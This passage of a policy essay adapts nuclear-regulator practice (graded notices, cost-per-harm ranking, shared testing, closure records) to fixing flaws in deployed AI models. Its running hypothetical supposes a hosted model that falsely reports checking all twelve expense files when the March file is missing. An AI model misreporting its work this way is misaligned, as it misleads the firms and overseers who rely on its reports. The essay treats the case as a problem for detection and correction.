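Suppose 20,000 businesses use a hosted model to work through documents. One of them, an accounting firm, uses the model through a software vendor that adds its own system instructions. The firm asks the model to check twelve monthly expense files. The March file is missing, but the model reports that it checked all twelve.

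| Step | Who acts | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The firm tells the vendor, which tells the developer | The request, the list of files, the model's reply and the exact version |
| Check of deployments | Developer and vendors | Tests with missing files on each version and set of instructions; logs that show a failed file read followed by a claim of success |
| Ranking | Developer, then a shared body if other companies' models may have the flaw | The failure rate, the number of users and what the model can do unsupervised |
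| Interim measure | Developer, vendors and firms | The same tests, rerun with the measure in place |
| Correction | Developer | New tests, including some for faults that the correction might introduce |
| Verification | An independent tester and a sample of firms | Tests the developer has not seen, run in real products |
| Closure | A regulator or shared body | The remaining failure rate and a list of uncorrected versions |

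The process could easily fail at the first step. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. The vendor may therefore hear about the March file and treat it as a single mistake. Automatic monitoring would not make up for the missing reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A false claim of success is especially hard to spot because it looks like a finished task.

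To check other deployments, the developer runs 1,000 tasks with a missing file. The model falsely reports success in 40 of them with the vendor's instructions and in 10 without. The flaw is therefore in the weights, and the instructions make it worse. The developer has to correct the weights for everyone and warn other vendors about instructions like these.

As an interim measure, the developer could add software that compares the record of file reads with the model's reply, and firms could have a person count the files. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists stronger measures, from restricting particular users, features or uses to shutting the model down. Here it would be reasonable to block unsupervised tasks that nobody can undo, such as deleting the original files after processing them.

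The correction will probably lower the failure rate without ending the failures. As Wei and Heim note, safety faults in AI are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself than security faults. If the developer promises a failure rate below 0.1%, it would take about 3,000 tests without a failure to support that claim with 95% confidence. A firm that runs 100 tests will almost certainly discover a flaw that causes failures 4% of the time. But if the correction has only reduced the rate to 1%, the firm has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, so its tests alone can't confirm that the correction met the promised rate. Thirty firms running 100 tests each could confirm it if they used the model in similar enough ways to combine their results.

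### Trying the ranking formula

The NRC's old formula divided the cost of a fix by the radiation dose it would prevent across all affected reactors. For an AI model, the harm in dollars can take the place of the dose:

| Input | Invented value | Can anyone estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| C, cost of the correction | $600,000 | Yes, from the developer's and vendors' costs |
| N, number of deployments | 20,000 | Yes for a hosted model, no for downloaded weights |
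| F, harmful failures prevented per deployment per year | 0.4 | Only in part |
| T, years until the model retires | 0.5 | Roughly, if the developer has set a date |
| D, harm per failure | $500 | No |

F is the product of several estimates. Each business gives the model 50,000 tasks a year, and one in 500 involves a missing file, or 100 tasks. The model falsely reports success in 4% of those, or four, and people catch nine out of ten false reports before they do harm. That leaves 0.4 a year. Tests can measure the 4% rate, and logs can show how many tasks involve missing files. But nobody knows what share of false reports people catch, because nobody complains about the ones they miss.

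The correction would prevent 20,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4,000 harmful failures, or $2 million of harm. It would cost 30 cents per dollar of harm avoided, so it is worth making. If the average harm were $100, the correction would cost $1.50 per dollar and fail the test. If one of the 4,000 failures caused a $50 million loss, the cost would be about 1 cent per dollar.

AI has no equivalent of the NRC's standard table of doses for D, and the same flaw might lose a receipt in one office and a patient's test result in another. Public incident records can't yet provide the frequency either. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments counts as one incident or many, so one database might record this flaw once and another 4,000 times.

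The formula can also undervalue corrections to short-lived models. It counts only a model's six-month lifetime, but if later versions inherit the flaw over two years, the same correction would prevent 16,000 failures.

It would be easier to defend a rough ranking based on the worst thing the model could do before a person checks its work. The NRC did something similar by ranking an issue on safety alone when no fix was evident.

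### Objections and replies

A process designed for reactors could still help a developer that can change every hosted copy within hours, because a quick change is not always a good one. Nuclear regulators from the United States, Britain and Canada have called AI's pace "somewhat antithetical" to their industry's slow way of making changes, MeriTalk reported. But Anthropic needed about a month to correct one of its 2025 serving faults, and an instruction it added in 2026 to shorten replies made results worse. A hurried instruction to report every missing file might make the model in the example stop work over files it doesn't need. The developer should put an interim measure in place quickly and then test it. PWR owners also acted first and tested later with their sump strainers, although the testing took far too long.

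Deployers can't inspect a model's weights as licensees inspect pipes, but licensees often relied on indirect evidence too. They judged cracks in steam generator tubes by electrical signals and fire barriers by furnace tests on specimens. A deployer can likewise test how the model behaves in its own product. Finding the cause of a flaw is harder. Ortega would give the government agency some access to the model's inner workings, but notes that current tools can't reliably explain why a model produced a particular output. According to Brundage (2026), outsiders also lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Deployers can show that a flaw is present, but they must depend on the developer or a well-equipped tester to judge whether it will return.

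The objection about open weights is the hardest to answer, because nobody can recall a downloaded file. Ortega leaves open-weight models out of the proposal, but suggests that the company hosting one could be responsible for reporting incidents. That would cover a company that runs an open model for customers, but not a business that runs its own copy. The publisher could still issue a warning, a test for the flaw and a corrected file, and download sites could let users sign up for warnings. These steps would help only attentive operators, so the nuclear process would work poorly for open weights.

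The NRC's letters work partly because an order may follow, and no US agency has comparable power over AI models. The framework for advanced models in a June 2026 executive order is voluntary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that developers also choose whether to submit models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a budget of $15 million. In September, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is also voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

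The government can sometimes stop a model by other means. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Third Way. Suspending a model is far out of proportion to a flaw like the missing March file. Large customers could fill part of the gap by writing duties to notify and reply into their contracts. But small firms have less bargaining power, and a contract doesn't help members of the public who are harmed by the flaw.

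Some nuclear issues took decades to resolve, but developers replace AI models within months, so the NRC's timetable would be too slow to be useful. Days for an interim measure and weeks for verification would be more suitable. Replacing a model does not necessarily remove its flaws, however. Davis-Besse's second vessel head cracked because its nozzles were made of the same alloy as the first head's, and a new model may have an old flaw if the developer trains it in the same way. Records should therefore be organized by flaw rather than by model, and the developer should repeat the missing-file tests on every new version.

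### Which parts to adopt

Graded notices are the easiest part to copy. A developer could describe a minor flaw in a notice that needs no reply, and send an urgent notice when vendors need to act. In the example, the developer should send every vendor a notice, with the test attached, as soon as it has reproduced the flaw. Developers would have to be selective, because people stop reading when there are too many notices. People can miss warnings even when there are few, as an NRC inspector overseeing Davis-Besse missed the ones about boric acid. If attackers could exploit a flaw, the developer should tell the people who can fix it before telling the public.

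Mandatory replies would do the most to correct flaws that several developers share, because companies would have to check for a flaw before answering. The duty to reply should fall mainly on developers, since there are few of them, and on companies that deploy models in dangerous uses. Asking all 20,000 businesses about missing files would create a lot of paperwork. The questions also have to be precise. Wei and Heim describe state laws that excused companies from reporting stolen data if it was encrypted, so companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. Voluntary reporting is a weak substitute. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined a voluntary scheme modeled on a successful one in aviation.

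However, the threat of penalties can discourage people from reporting near misses. The aviation scheme avoids this problem because NASA, which runs it, does not regulate airlines. It has collected more than two million reports since 1975. AI would probably need a similar confidential channel alongside the mandatory replies.

Shared testing bodies make good technical sense because no single deployer could verify the correction in the example. The Frontier Model Forum already includes every major US developer except xAI, but it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, according to the legal-policy site Lawfare. Google has proposed a federally supervised industry body that would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.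 Such a body would also need to examine released models, because a flaw like the missing-file one may appear only in ordinary use.

E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, as voluntary and based on the idea that one accident can damage the whole industry. AI companies have less reason to help each other, since a rival's failure may bring them customers. A body shared by AI companies should therefore have outside members and publish its methods. It should also choose and run the tests itself, as the Thermo-Lag case shows, because there the manufacturer ran many of its own fire tests.

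Limits set in advance work when somebody can measure the flaw. Before release, a developer could promise that a model will falsely report success in no more than 0.1% of tasks with a missing file, and that it will restrict unsupervised work if the rate goes higher. That would settle what counts as a failure before the developer has a reason to excuse one. The promise must also specify the instructions and tools used in the test, because in the example the vendor's instructions quadrupled the rate. Limits are much less useful for flaws that nobody has thought of. They can also be based on the wrong measurement, as the 40% rule for steam generator tubes was for short cracks.

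Developers could start publishing closure records now, without a new law or institution. A useful record would give the failure rate before and after the correction, who measured it, which versions still have the flaw and what result would reopen the case. The NRC's records can fall short of this standard. When it closed the heavy-loads issue, for example, it gave no recent drop rate. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 48 incidents with recorded responses in a public database of AI incidents, and noted that such databases lack the specialist investigators who work on aviation accidents. Companies may keep fewer records if they fear lawsuits, as Wei and Heim warn, so customers or regulators should specify what the records must contain before a flaw appears.
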